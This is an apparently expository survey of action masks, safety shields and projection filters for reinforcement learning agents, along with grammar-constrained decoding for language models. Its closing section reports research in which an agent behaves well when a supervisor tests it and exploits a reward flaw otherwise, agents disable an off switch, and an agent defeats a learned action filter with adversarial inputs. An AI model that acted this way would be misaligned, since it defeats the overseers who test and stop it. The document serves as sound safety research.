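The wall is 12 m away and the car chooses an action once a second. If it keeps its speed for another second, it ends up 2 m from the wall, so a mask that checks only for a collision in the next second allows it. At the next decision, every action leads to a crash. Even with full braking, the car hits the wall at about 8.9 m/s.

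An *invariant safe set* fixes this. It is a set of safe states in which every state has at least one action that is certain to keep the agent in the set. The maximal safe set Ω\* from the previous section is the largest such set, but a smaller one also works. The mask permits an action only if all its possible next states are in the set. An agent that starts in the set therefore always has a permitted action, because every permitted action keeps it there.

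For the car, the set contains every combination of distance *d* and speed *v* with *d* ≥ *v*²/10. At 12 m from the wall and 10 m/s, the car is in the set because it needs 10 m to stop. Keeping that speed for a second would leave it only 2 m, so the mask rules that out. Braking for a second would leave it 4.5 m from the wall at 5 m/s, where it needs 2.5 m to stop, so the mask allows braking.

Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024) write in *Safety Through Permissibility* that shields can guarantee safety only for a single step, and give the example of a vehicle that turns too late to overcome its momentum. This is true of a shield that tests only whether the next state is safe. A shield built on an invariant set isn't limited to a single step if its model of the vehicle is right.

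Krasowski and colleagues describe two ways to do this. A designer can compute an invariant set in advance, so that the check at each step only tests whether the next states belong to it. Alternatively, the check can search at each step for a plan that begins with the proposed action and ends in a state where the system can remain safe, such as a standstill.

A designer can instead add a safety margin by hand, which takes less computation. In a task where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart and fails if the pole tilts by 12°, Politowicz and colleagues barred pushes that would worsen the tilt once it passed 3°. They point out that such a rule restricts the agent's actions but doesn't guarantee that it avoids unsafe states. Looking ahead prevents only the failures that the designer has described. In the same experiment, a rival shield simulated the future before approving each action,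 but its safety rule was incomplete, so it approved actions that led to failure.

### Masks for risks and budgets

The car's movements are predictable. When chance is involved, there may be no action that is certain to be safe, and the designer has to decide how much risk to permit. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present a tool that builds masks from a probabilistic model of the environment. It defines the risk of an action as

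$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; p_{\min}(s')$$

where *p*min(*s'*) is the lowest probability of eventual failure that any policy could achieve from the next state. The mask permits an action if its risk is at most a threshold δ. The tool calculates all the risks once, before training, and looks them up at each step.

In one of their test environments, the agent crosses a grid of slippery tiles beside lava. They trained agents with thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, and others without a shield, and averaged five runs of each. Both shielded agents reached high rewards early and rarely fell in. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward, but it fell into the lava throughout training. In a second environment, an opponent patrols a fixed route and can catch the agent on its way to a goal. With a threshold of zero, calculated for an opponent that makes the worst possible moves,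 the shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid capture reliably. The tool currently has to list every state of its model, so it works only for small environments.

The threshold applies to each action separately, so the risk can build up over a run. The formula assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible after the current step, but the agent may use the full threshold again at the next one. With δ = 1%, an agent that takes a 1% chance of failure at each of 100 decisions fails with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. A threshold of zero avoids this problem.

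A mask can also enforce a cost budget over a whole run. In *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026), the mask permits an action only if the lowest expected cost that could follow from it fits within the remaining budget. Subtracting each cost as it occurs is enough in a predictable environment, but it can leave the agent with no permitted action when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose that 5 units remain, and that an action that costs nothing leads half the time to a state where no further cost is necessary and half the time to one where at least 10 more units are unavoidable. The lowest expected cost is 5, so the mask permits the action. After the bad outcome, 5 units are left but every continuation costs at least 10, so the mask permits no action.

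Brahmanage and Kumar solve this by adjusting the budget to the outcome. Ignoring discounting, the agent in this example gets a new budget of 10 after the bad outcome and 0 after the good one, which still averages 5. They prove that a permitted action then always exists and that the expected total cost stays within the original budget. Individual runs can still exceed the budget because it limits only the average.

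They tested the method on 38 simulated tasks in which the agent learns only from recorded data. Its average cost was 57%, 67% and 81% of the budget in the three groups of tasks. Four rival methods could also adapt to different budgets, but only CAPS kept its average cost within budget in every group. The new method and CAPS earned similar rewards in the first two groups. In the third, a set of driving tasks, the new method scored 0.69 and CAPS scored 0.38. In a task based on ship records from the Singapore Strait, the new method had a higher success rate than CAPS (88% against 73%) but also slightly more close encounters with other ships (a rate of 0.26 against 0.23).

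These results are only indirect evidence for masking, because the trained agents had no hard mask. Brahmanage and Kumar trained them on combinations of state, action and budget that the mask would permit, and relied on the learning algorithm's tendency to stay close to its training data.

### Masking text one token at a time

Language models write text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. When a program needs output in a strict format, such as a valid database query, it can mask the tokens that would break the format. This is called *grammar-constrained decoding* because a formal grammar usually defines which outputs are legal. According to *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025), the mask removes any token after which no legal completion exists, which prevents dead ends. The mask does not account for how likely the model is to write one of the legal completions.

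Suppose a model starts with token X 90% of the time and token Y 10% of the time. It goes on to produce a legal output in 10% of cases after X and in all cases after Y. One way to enforce the format is to let the model finish each output and discard the illegal ones. Of all outputs, 9% (0.9 × 0.1) are legal and start with X, and 10% (0.1 × 1) are legal and start with Y, so X comes first in 0.09/0.19, or 47%, of the legal outputs. Masking invalid tokens at each step instead leaves X at 90%, because both X and Y have some legal completion and the mask removes neither.

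Masking can change which output ranks first. If X and Y have one legal completion each, the output that starts with Y has a probability of 0.10 and the one that starts with X has 0.09. Filtering complete outputs and picking the most probable gives Y, while picking the most probable permitted token at each step gives X. The previous section's result still holds for complete options, but here the mask and the ranking both apply to fragments, whose quality depends on what can follow them.

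*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker case. A model writes five-digit binary strings, all equally likely. The grammar allows every string that starts with 1, but only 00000 among those that start with 0. That makes 17 legal strings, so 00000 should appear 1 time in 17. With token masking it appears half the time, because the model picks 0 as its first digit half the time and the mask then forces the other four to be 0.

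Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, identified the missing factor. As Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, restate it, the correct probability of the next token satisfies

$$P(w_i \mid w_{1:i-1}, \text{legal}) \;\propto\; P(w_i \mid w_{1:i-1}) \cdot c(w_{1:i})$$

where *c* is the probability that the unmasked model would turn the text so far into a legal output. In the example, *c* is 0.1 after X and 1 after Y. Token masking in effect rounds every value of *c* above zero up to 1.

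### Ways to correct token masking

Rejecting whole outputs gives the right proportions without calculating *c*, but it can be very slow. When Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues asked a model with 8 billion parameters for test files in a strict database format, 2 of 500 outputs were legal. At that rate, each legal file takes about 250 attempts.

Park and colleagues proposed ASAp, which records every illegal output it encounters and subtracts that output's probability from later estimates, so the estimates eventually approach the correct ones. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that this works well when a few errors account for most of the illegal probability, but slowly when there are many, because the method has to discover each one. On the database task, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues found that 100 outputs from ASAp were further from the correct distribution than outputs from plain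 masking.

Their own method starts with a masked output, then repeatedly proposes a replacement by cutting the text at some point and rewriting the rest under the mask. To accept or reject each replacement, it compares how probable the two texts are under the unmasked model with how often masking would produce each. In the example with one legal completion each, it always accepts a switch from X to Y but accepts a switch from Y to X only 1 time in 10. In the long run, X comes first 47% of the time, as it should.

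After ten such steps, the outputs were between 2.1 and 5.1 times closer to the correct distribution than those from plain masking, depending on how the method chose where to cut. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues then used the database files to test software automatically. Files from the version that tested the most code exercised 33.7% of the program's branches, compared with 28.3% for masked files. A different version came closest to the correct distribution, so matching the model's preferences is only a rough guide to usefulness.

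Özgü and colleagues estimate *c* directly. They collect 1,000 unmasked outputs for each grammar, record which ones are legal, and train a small model to predict legality from the current position in the grammar and the next token. On 12 of 14 grammars, multiplying each permitted token's probability by this prediction brought the outputs closer to the correct distribution than masking did. The method took an average of 2.5 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. Results on four database queries were mixed, and plain masking was best on one.

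All these methods try to preserve the model's preferences among legal outputs. *AdapTrack* (2025) defines this to mean that if one legal output is twice as probable as another without the constraint, it should stay twice as probable with it. *GrammarRL* (2026) has a different goal. It keeps the mask and trains the model on rewards for complete outputs, so the model can learn to avoid first tokens that lead to poor results under the mask. This resembles how the agents in the previous section learned with their filter on.

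### When the mask removes everything

A mask can leave no permitted action, for instance because the agent started outside the invariant set or the model behind the mask was wrong. The masking formula then divides by zero. The failure is harder to notice with the usual programming shortcut, which sets the score of every forbidden action to the same huge negative number. Softmax then gives all the actions equal probability, and the agent picks at random among forbidden actions.

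The designer therefore needs to decide in advance what the agent should do if the filter removes every option. Pranger and Könighofer's tool permits the lowest-risk actions, even though they exceed the threshold. This works because risks can be ranked. A yes-or-no rule doesn't rank the actions it forbids, so the agent needs a fallback action that is always allowed, like the hotel agent's option of booking nothing.

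### When the mask removes too much

A cautious check also rejects safe actions that it can't verify. Suppose the car's designer isn't sure of the brakes and assumes 4 m/s² instead of 5. The stopping distance becomes 12.5 m, so a car 12 m from the wall is treated as unable to stop and the mask permits no action, even though the real car could still stop. This caution is sensible if it applies early enough to slow the car down further back.

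Similarly, tokens in text don't always line up with the symbols of a grammar, so a crude mask can bar a token that spans two symbols even though the text it spells is legal. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that such mismatches can substantially lower task accuracy. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) studies a different mismatch, between the programs a constraint allows and the programs the user wants. When the two matched, constraints helped a small model more than a large one.

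Wrongly removed options are hard to notice in a filter-then-rank design. If a mask removes option C by mistake, the agent books D and nothing looks wrong, whereas a safety filter that blocks C after the agent proposes it would have repeated proposals of C in its log. Finding the masking error requires recording the agent's scores before the mask applies and looking for barred options that score well. However, those scores may be meaningless for actions the agent has never been able to try.

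### When the rules change

A mask enforces a new prohibition immediately, without further training. If the company bars C tomorrow, the hotel agent books D. A mask alone isn't quite enough for an agent that acts repeatedly, because the agent's value estimates for earlier states still assume that C will be available later. The agent may therefore head for a state that was valuable mainly because it offered C.

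Lifting a prohibition is harder. If the company allows B after all, an agent that trained with B masked has never booked it or received a reward for it. Its score for B reflects the network's initial weights or what it has inferred from similar options. The agent might ignore B although it is worth 9, or choose it confidently for no good reason. Huang and Ontañón's agents, for example, had learned a great deal about gathering resources but still gave mostly invalid orders on the larger maps once the mask was removed. An agent therefore needs further training after a rule is relaxed, so that it can try the newly permitted actions where mistakes do little harm.

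## Ranking first: correcting the action the agent has chosen

Unlike a mask, a safety filter only has to check the action the agent proposes. This usually takes less computation, and a designer can add the filter to an agent whose policy is already fixed. But when the filter blocks a proposal, something other than the agent has to pick a replacement. How it picks the replacement affects the agent's performance and what the agent can learn from the result.

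### Three kinds of correction

The correction closest to filter-then-rank uses a ranked list. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) lets the agent submit several actions in order of preference. The filter executes the first safe one, and if none is safe, it picks a safe action that isn't on the list. If the hotel agent lists only B, the filter has to choose among C, D and E without their values, and a random choice has an average value of (7 + 4 + 0)/3, or about 3.7. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) points out that the designer has to fix the length of the list in advance.

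Action replacement uses a single proposal. The executed action is

$$a^{\varphi} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \varphi(s,a) = 1 \\ \psi(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where φ is the permission check and ψ(*s*) is either a random permitted action or the output of a fallback controller. A fallback controller needs only one action that is known to be safe. Krasowski and colleagues call it the only feasible option when there is no time to compute the whole permitted set.

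Action projection instead looks for the permitted action nearest to the proposal:

$$a^{\varphi} = \arg\min_{\hat{a}} \; \lVert \hat{a} - a \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \varphi(s,\hat{a}) = 1$$

If a car may steer between −5° and 20°, a proposal of 28° becomes 20° and a proposal of −12° becomes −5°.

Some methods fall between replacement and projection. Krasowski and colleagues describe one in which the filter draws several random actions near the blocked one, executes the closest one that passes, and uses a fallback if none does. Another method moves the system as far from danger as it can, which its designers argued works better than the smallest correction when the real environment is uncertain.

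### Where the constraints come from

To solve the projection problem, a computer needs the permission check in the form of equations or inequalities. One common source is a *control barrier function*, a function *h*(*s*) that measures the remaining safety margin and is negative outside the safe set. The filter limits how fast the margin may shrink:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\kappa\, h(s)$$

Here κ is a positive constant. The margin is allowed to shrink quickly when it is large but not at all when it is zero, so it never becomes negative.

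Take the car from the previous section, which can brake at up to 5 m/s². Its margin is its distance from the wall minus its stopping distance, *h* = *d* − *v*²/10. At 12 m from the wall and 10 m/s, the margin is 2 m. If the car brakes at rate *u*, the margin changes by −*v*(1 − *u*/5) metres per second. With κ = 1 per second, the constraint is

$$10\left(1 - \frac{u}{5}\right) \le 2, \quad \text{so} \quad u \ge 4 \text{ m/s}^2$$

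If the agent proposes no braking, the projection brakes at 4 m/s². At 20 m from the wall, the margin is 10 m and the filter leaves the same proposal alone. (This assumes that the filter adjusts the brakes continuously. A car that acts once a second needs a further allowance.)

Because the braking rate enters this constraint linearly, the projection is a *quadratic program*, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently. Finding a suitable *h* is harder, especially when obstacles move.

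A *predictive filter* constrains the agent's action by requiring a plan that ends where the system can remain safe, as some masks do. But the plan can begin with a different action from the one the agent proposed. The filter looks for a safe plan whose first action is as close to the proposal as possible, executes that action and plans again at the next step. If it can't find a new plan, it continues with the old one, which still ends somewhere safe.

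Designers can also combine projection with a fallback. Wu and colleagues trained robots to play a touchdown game. The robots' filter took a fixed number of search steps towards the nearest action certified by a learned safety estimate. If the search failed, a learned fallback policy took over.

### How corrections change the mix of actions

Suppose an untrained agent proposes steering angles spread evenly between −30° and 30°, and only −5° to 20° is safe. Of every 60 proposals, about 25 pass. The three corrections do very different things with the other 35:

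| Correction | What happens to the 35 blocked proposals |
|---|---|
| Random replacement | spread evenly between −5° and 20° |
| Fixed fallback | all become the same angle |
| Projection | 25 become exactly −5° and 10 become exactly 20° |

With projection, more than half of the executed actions therefore lie on the boundary of the permitted set, and the agent gets less experience with the actions inside it. Boundary actions also tend to leave few permitted actions for the next step. Krasowski and colleagues found in experiments that a few unsafe proposals in a row could make the permitted set very small.

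Random replacement explores the whole permitted set, but it doesn't use what the agent has learned about which actions are good. Both kinds of correction can cause problems for *on-policy* learning algorithms, which assume that the actions in their training data came from the current policy. Masking avoids this mismatch because the agent itself chooses from the permitted set.

### The benchmark of Krasowski and colleagues

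Krasowski and colleagues (2022; journal version 2023) ran what they describe as the first experimental comparison of replacement, projection and masking. The two simulated tasks were balancing an inverted pendulum and keeping a quadrotor drone, which could move only in a vertical plane, at a fixed point despite random disturbances. They trained agents with five algorithms (TD3, SAC, DQN, and PPO with continuous and with discrete actions), using ten random seeds for each configuration. All the filters used the same invariant safe set.

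Every filtered agent stayed safe during training, while the unfiltered agents as a group still had violations after their performance levelled off. On the pendulum, most trained agents earned about the same reward. The quadrotor task showed clearer differences. Averaged over the five algorithms, random replacement earned more than projection or masking. The table shows how the trained agents did in 30 test episodes. Rewards closer to zero are better, and the intervention rate is the share of steps in which the filter changed the action.

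| Algorithm | Reward, replacement | Reward, projection | Interventions, replacement | Interventions, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 | −0.31 | 23% | 47% |
| PPO, discrete | −0.13 | −0.34 | 2% | 46% |
| TD3 | −0.19 | −0.25 | 12% | 26% |
| DQN | −0.05 | −0.09 | 0% | 12% |
| SAC | −0.15 | −0.20 | 5% | 52% |

Projection needed more interventions with every algorithm and earned less reward with all but one. Masking's results varied more by algorithm. It beat the other two methods with TD3 (−0.16) but did worse than both with continuous PPO (−0.43). For continuous actions, it used the box-shaped mask from the previous section, which excludes some permitted actions.

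A fallback controller did worse than random replacement with every algorithm except continuous PPO. That ranking may depend on the task, since Krasowski and colleagues cite an energy management study in which the fallback did better.

The tasks probably favoured random replacement over projection because the target in both is at the centre of the safe set. When an agent close to the edge proposes something unsafe, a random safe action is likely to move it further inward than the nearest safe action would. Replacement wouldn't have this advantage in a task whose best actions are at the edge.

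### Four ways to record a correction

After a correction, the training data can describe what the agent proposed, what the filter executed, or both. Krasowski and colleagues tested four kinds of record. Suppose the hotel agent proposes B, the filter books D instead, and the penalty for triggering the filter is 1. The agent then learns from one of these records:

| Type of record | What it contains |
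|---|---|
| Naive | B earned 4 |
| Adaption penalty | B earned 3 |
| Safe action | D earned 4 |
| Both | B earned 3, and D earned 4 |

The penalty worked best on the quadrotor, with both replacement and projection. Averaged over the five algorithms, the test reward rose from −0.18 to −0.16 with replacement and from −0.24 to −0.21 with projection. Interventions fell from 8% to 6% of steps with replacement and from 37% to 24% with projection. But TD3 with replacement did slightly worse with the penalty than without it.

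During training, recording the safe action helped projection but hurt replacement. The damage was greatest with PPO, an on-policy algorithm. With discrete actions and random replacement, PPO trained on the safe-action record had a test reward of −0.42 and needed corrections in 82% of steps, compared with −0.13 and 2% with the naive record. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that replacement changes the action more than projection does, so the recorded action is less likely to be one the policy would have chosen. They recommend the safe-action record only for off-policy algorithms, which can learn from actions the policy did not choose.

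Krasowski and colleagues also warn against generalising from two simple stabilisation tasks. A constant penalty was enough here, but other tasks might need careful tuning, or the agent might find a way to avoid the penalty without doing the task. With projection, small numerical errors sometimes left the optimisation problem without a solution, so the filter needed a backup. Based on this experience, they advise against projection unless the designer already has a control barrier function or a predictive controller.

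Later work suggests that this advice is too broad. It explains much of why projection did badly and shows that changing the training procedure can help.

### Why blocked proposals can teach the agent nothing

If the car may steer no further than 20°, projection changes proposals of 21°, 25° and 30° to 20°, so all three lead to the same next state and earn the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025).

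Aliasing does little harm if 20° is the best permitted angle, since the car steers at 20° anyway. But suppose the best angle is 10° and the agent currently proposes 28°. If a learning algorithm makes small changes to the proposal, such as 27° or 29°, the car would still steer at 20°, so the results would give the algorithm no signal to move towards 10°.

When an action has several components, only part of the signal disappears. Suppose the agent also controls the throttle, and the filter limits the throttle but not the steering. The agent can still learn to steer better, because different steering angles have different results, but it can't learn from the reward that its throttle proposals are too high. In general, the signal disappears in the direction perpendicular to the boundary of the permitted set. At a corner, where several limits meet, the agent loses more of it.

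### Putting the filter in the environment or in the policy

Markgraf and colleagues compared two ways to train with projection. In *safe-environment* training, the filter is part of the environment, and the agent observes only the results of corrections. In *safe-policy* training, the projection is the last layer of the agent's own neural network, so the learning algorithm can calculate how changing the proposed action would change the executed one.

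They proved that the best achievable value is the same whether the projection counts as part of the agent or part of the environment. Either way, the agent proposes an action, the projection corrects it, and the environment responds to the corrected action. This fits the theorem in the section on when the order makes no difference, which also treats the filter as part of the environment.

The route to that optimum can differ, however. TD3 has a policy that outputs one definite action in each state, and a second network, the *critic*, that estimates the action's long-run value *Q*. It improves the policy by following the slope of *Q*. If θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters and Φ for the projection, the two versions average these products over the states the agent visits:

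$$\text{filter in the environment:} \quad \nabla_\theta \pi(s)\; \nabla_a Q(s,a)$$

$$\text{filter in the policy:} \quad \nabla_\theta \pi(s)\; \nabla_a \Phi(s,a)\; \nabla_{a^\varphi} Q(s,a^\varphi)$$

The update is zero for proposals above 20° with either expression. In the first, aliasing makes the true value flat there, so a perfect critic would have a slope of zero. In the second, Φ(*s*, *a*) equals 20° for all these proposals, so the slope of Φ is zero.

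In practice, the first problem is often milder because an imperfect neural network critic tends to smooth over the flat region and may leave a useful slope there. The zero in the second expression comes from the projection itself, so the critic's accuracy doesn't affect it.

Some algorithms avoid this difference. A2C, for example, chooses actions at random from a learned distribution and estimates the value of states rather than actions. Markgraf and colleagues proved that, from the same starting point, A2C makes identical updates wherever the filter is placed.

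### Restoring the signal

With the filter in the environment, the usual remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

$$r_{\text{new}} = r - w\, \lVert a - a^{\varphi} \rVert^2$$

A proposal of 28° now receives a penalty of 64*w* and one of 24° a penalty of 16*w*, so the agent can reduce its penalty by moving back towards 20°. A constant penalty, like the one in the earlier benchmark, is the same for both proposals and gives the agent no incentive to choose 24° over 28°. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier studies in which proportional penalties often did better than constant ones, including experiments on a real quadrotor.

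A reward penalty can't fix the zero slope when the filter is in the policy. One remedy adds the squared size of the correction directly to the quantity the policy is trained to minimise. This can push proposals back to the boundary but no further, because the added term is zero once the proposal is safe. Markgraf and colleagues proposed a second critic that estimates all future penalties. It can favour actions well inside the permitted set if they make later corrections less likely.

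They tested these remedies on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a robot navigating around obstacles, and a building whose battery and heat pump the agent controlled. The table gives TD3's average returns over seven training runs. Higher (less negative) returns are better, and the columns with remedies show the setting with the best return.

| Task | Environment, no remedy | Environment, penalty | Policy, no remedy | Policy, best remedy |
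|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, putting the filter in the policy did much worse on three of the four tasks, partly because several training runs never converged. The remedies for that version helped on every task. The second critic did best on the pendulum, quadrotor and building tasks. The simpler remedy did best on the navigation task, where an obstacle always stood between the robot and its goal and the best safe action was usually on the boundary.

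The last column has a small built-in advantage because it shows the best of eight settings (two remedies with four weights each), while the penalty column shows the best of four. The better results also took far more computation, since training with the filter in the policy took roughly 4 to 12 times as long.

These results also qualify the earlier finding that penalties help. For TD3 with the filter in the environment, every penalty weight lowered the return on the pendulum and in the building. With A2C, a penalty raised the pendulum return from −177 to −25 at the best weight, but it made navigation worse at every weight. Penalising corrections doesn't necessarily reduce their number either, since the filter intervened 100 times per navigation episode at the two highest weights, compared with 57 without a penalty.

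Learning can stall even when the filter is part of the environment. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training runs that stalled completely. If the filter maps much of the action range to the same action early in training, the critic can learn that the action doesn't affect the value, and the policy then gets no learning signal. Adding a penalty proportional to the correction restored the signal.

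### Adding a filter only at deployment

A designer who can't retrain an agent can still correct the actions it proposes. Alshiekh and colleagues consider this the main advantage of putting the shield after the agent, which needs no information about the shield. But the agent's predictions of what will happen next are wrong whenever the shield changes its action.

Jin and colleagues showed how much an agent's success can depend on the fallback. They trained an agent to cross a small grid, then placed new obstacles across its usual route. A simple filter replaced each unsafe move with "stop". The agent stopped in front of the obstacle, kept proposing the same move, and never got past it. In a second grid, a gate that had been open during training stayed closed until the third time step. The same filter produced the best possible path, because the agent waited at the gate and went through as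 soon as it opened. If the gate had stayed closed for much longer, going around would have been better.

Their own filter checks whether the agent's policy might become unsafe within the next *N* steps. If so, the filter makes a temporary copy of the agent's value estimates for nearby states, updates the copy by simulating moves with the safety corrections switched on, and picks an action from the updated values. In the first grid, the agent still got caught in a loop with *N* = 0 but found a way round with *N* = 1. With *N* = 1, its paths in both grids were about 6% longer than the shortest possible, averaged over several starting positions. The method needs a model of the environment, and Jin and colleagues tested it only on grids of at most 49 cells.

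A filter can also end up correcting the same action repeatedly. Suppose a car's policy always accelerates towards a wall. The filter brakes until the car is slow enough to be safe, then the policy accelerates again and the filter brakes again. Oh and colleagues cite earlier reports of this "chattering" in control systems whose policies don't take the filter into account.

*Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) describes a humanoid robot following a reference movement that takes its hand into an obstacle, a ball. When the filter holds the hand back, the tracking error increases, which makes the controller reach forward again. The robot oscillated violently and knocked the ball out of place. So a filter that corrects each command may still fail to prevent contact if the controller keeps counteracting its corrections.

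Adding the filter during training can reduce such conflicts. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) found that agents trained with a shield learned a near-optimal strategy within its limits. Agents that got the shield only after training could already have learned an unsafe strategy that contradicted it, so each intervention hurt performance more. But training with a filter also makes the agent depend on it. *CBF-RL* (2025) found that a policy trained only with a filter performed markedly worse when the filter was removed.

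A filter added at deployment can still prevent a lot of harm, as it did in Tomashevskiy's driving experiment. That filter replaced each action it blocked with the available action that had the lowest predicted risk of getting too close to another vehicle. But Tomashevskiy didn't report how well the cars did at their driving tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether the filter made them worse at those tasks.

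Tomashevskiy does give a theoretical limit on that cost. If the filter intervenes with probability at most η at each step, and each intervention changes the immediate reward by at most Δ, the total value changes by at most

$$\frac{\eta\,\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

With interventions in 5% of steps, Δ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 5. However, the proof compares the proposed and executed actions in the same states, so it leaves out the effect of a correction on where the agent goes next. That effect can be much larger than the immediate one. In the blocked grid, a single stop delayed the agent by only one time step, but it left the agent where it would propose the same blocked move again.

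## What an agent learns when its actions are corrected

Suppose a filter turns every attempt to book room B into booking nothing. The hotel agent might learn to stop proposing B, or it might keep proposing B and get nothing each time. It might also find a way to get B past the filter. Which of these happens depends largely on the learning algorithm, and on whether the training data credit each result to the proposed action or to the executed one. (Language models can also respond to the wording of a refusal, which a later section covers.)

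### A model of modified actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, built a model for this question. A *modified-action Markov decision process* has the usual states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor, plus a function

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

which gives the probability that the environment receives action *a* in state *s* when the agent's policy is π. If nothing interferes, this is just π(*a* | *s*). For the hotel filter, the probability of B is zero, and the probability of E (booking nothing) is π(E | *s*) + π(B | *s*).

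The function can depend on the whole policy, including what the agent would do in other states. The model therefore also covers a supervisor that tests an agent in one place before letting it act in another.

Langlois and Everitt analysed four learning algorithms. Three of them learn an estimate of each action's long-run value. They all update the estimate for the executed action, but they differ in how they value the next state:

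| Algorithm | Value of the next state |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | the highest estimate for any action there |
| Virtual Sarsa | the estimate for an action drawn from the agent's own policy |
| Empirical Sarsa | the estimate for the action that the environment actually receives |

The fourth, an *evolution strategy*, tries variations of a whole policy and moves towards those with higher total rewards, without making such estimates.

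Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the values they would have learned if their actions had not been modified. When the filter turns B into E, the agent correctly learns that E earns 0, but nothing lowers its estimate for B. Empirical Sarsa accounts for modifications at later steps but ignores them for the current action, and in some environments it has nothing stable to converge to. The evolution strategy searches for the policy that earns the most with the modification in place.

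The convergence proof for Q-learning requires the environment to execute every action in every state again and again. A filter that always blocks action B violates that condition. The agent's estimate of B's value then never changes, so the agent keeps proposing B if its initial estimate was high and never proposes it if the estimate was low.

Jan Leike and colleagues earlier suggested that off-policy algorithms ignore modifications and on-policy ones adapt to them. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it is on-policy but learns the same policy as Q-learning.

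### One supervisor, four algorithms

In the main experiment, an agent first chooses whether to do a task in a simulation (Sim) or in reality (Real), and it ends up in the other place 10% of the time. It can then complete the task as intended, exploit a flaw in the reward, or abort. Completing the task earns 0 in Sim and 2 in Real, exploiting the flaw earns 1 in Sim and 3 in Real, and aborting earns −3 in either place.

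When the agent enters Real, a supervisor first runs its policy in Sim. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort.

Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times, and every run of a given algorithm produced the same policy. The last column follows from the rules above if random exploration is ignored.

| Algorithm | First choice | In Sim | In Real | Average reward |
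|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | exploit | exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | exploit | exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Sim | exploit | exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Real | complete | exploit | 2.7 |
| *Intended behaviour* | Real | complete | complete | 1.8 |

Q-learning estimates that exploiting the flaw is worth 3 in Real and 1 in Sim, so its estimate for choosing Real is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. The supervisor forces an abort every time, so the agent actually gets 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6. The agent could learn the value of 3 because it acted at random in 10% of training steps, so about 1 time in 15 the supervisor's test run showed some other action and the agent was free to exploit the flaw in Real.

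Empirical Sarsa learns that an abort usually follows entry into Real, so it chooses Sim and earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6. If it lands in Real by chance, it still tries to exploit the flaw, because it ignores what the supervisor will do to its current action.

The evolution strategy found the policy with the highest reward. That policy completes the task in Sim, which satisfies the supervisor, and exploits the flaw in Real. Completing the task in Sim lowers its reward by 1 point in the 10% of episodes that end there, but in the other 90% it earns 3 points instead of losing 3. The algorithm only compares total rewards, and nothing in it refers to a supervisor. The evolution strategy needed orders of magnitude more training data than the other algorithms.

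Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably the best of the four here, although they earn the least reward, because their repeated attempts make the flaw obvious to the supervisor. This helps only if somebody investigates the aborts. Agents can also get past checks outside three-state toy problems. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by William Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce adversarial examples that defeated a learned action filter.

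### Off switches and whisky

Ignoring modifications isn't always desirable. Langlois and Everitt also trained the four algorithms on two small grid tasks adapted from Leike and colleagues. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first presses a button that disables the off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which random moves replace 90% of its actions.

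Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch. None of them did what a designer would want in both tasks, because each algorithm either accounts for replaced actions or ignores the replacement, regardless of why the action was replaced.

A designer can get both results from Q-learning by changing which action the training data record. If they record the action the agent proposed before a drunken move replaced it, Q-learning treats the randomness as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. In the off-switch case, recording the executed action leaves the agent with no incentive to disable the switch. This method works only when the replacement depends only on the state and the proposed action, so it can't represent the supervisor that tests the policy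 elsewhere.

Whether an agent learns from the proposed or the executed action also explains why the filtered agents in the theorem from Oh and colleagues do adapt. Their filter is part of the environment, so when it replaces a blocked proposal with a poor action, they attribute the result to the proposal. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training value estimates on the executed action, since they would otherwise assign outcomes to actions that never happened. This keeps the estimates accurate, but with Q-learning a correction then never lowers the score of the proposal that caused it.

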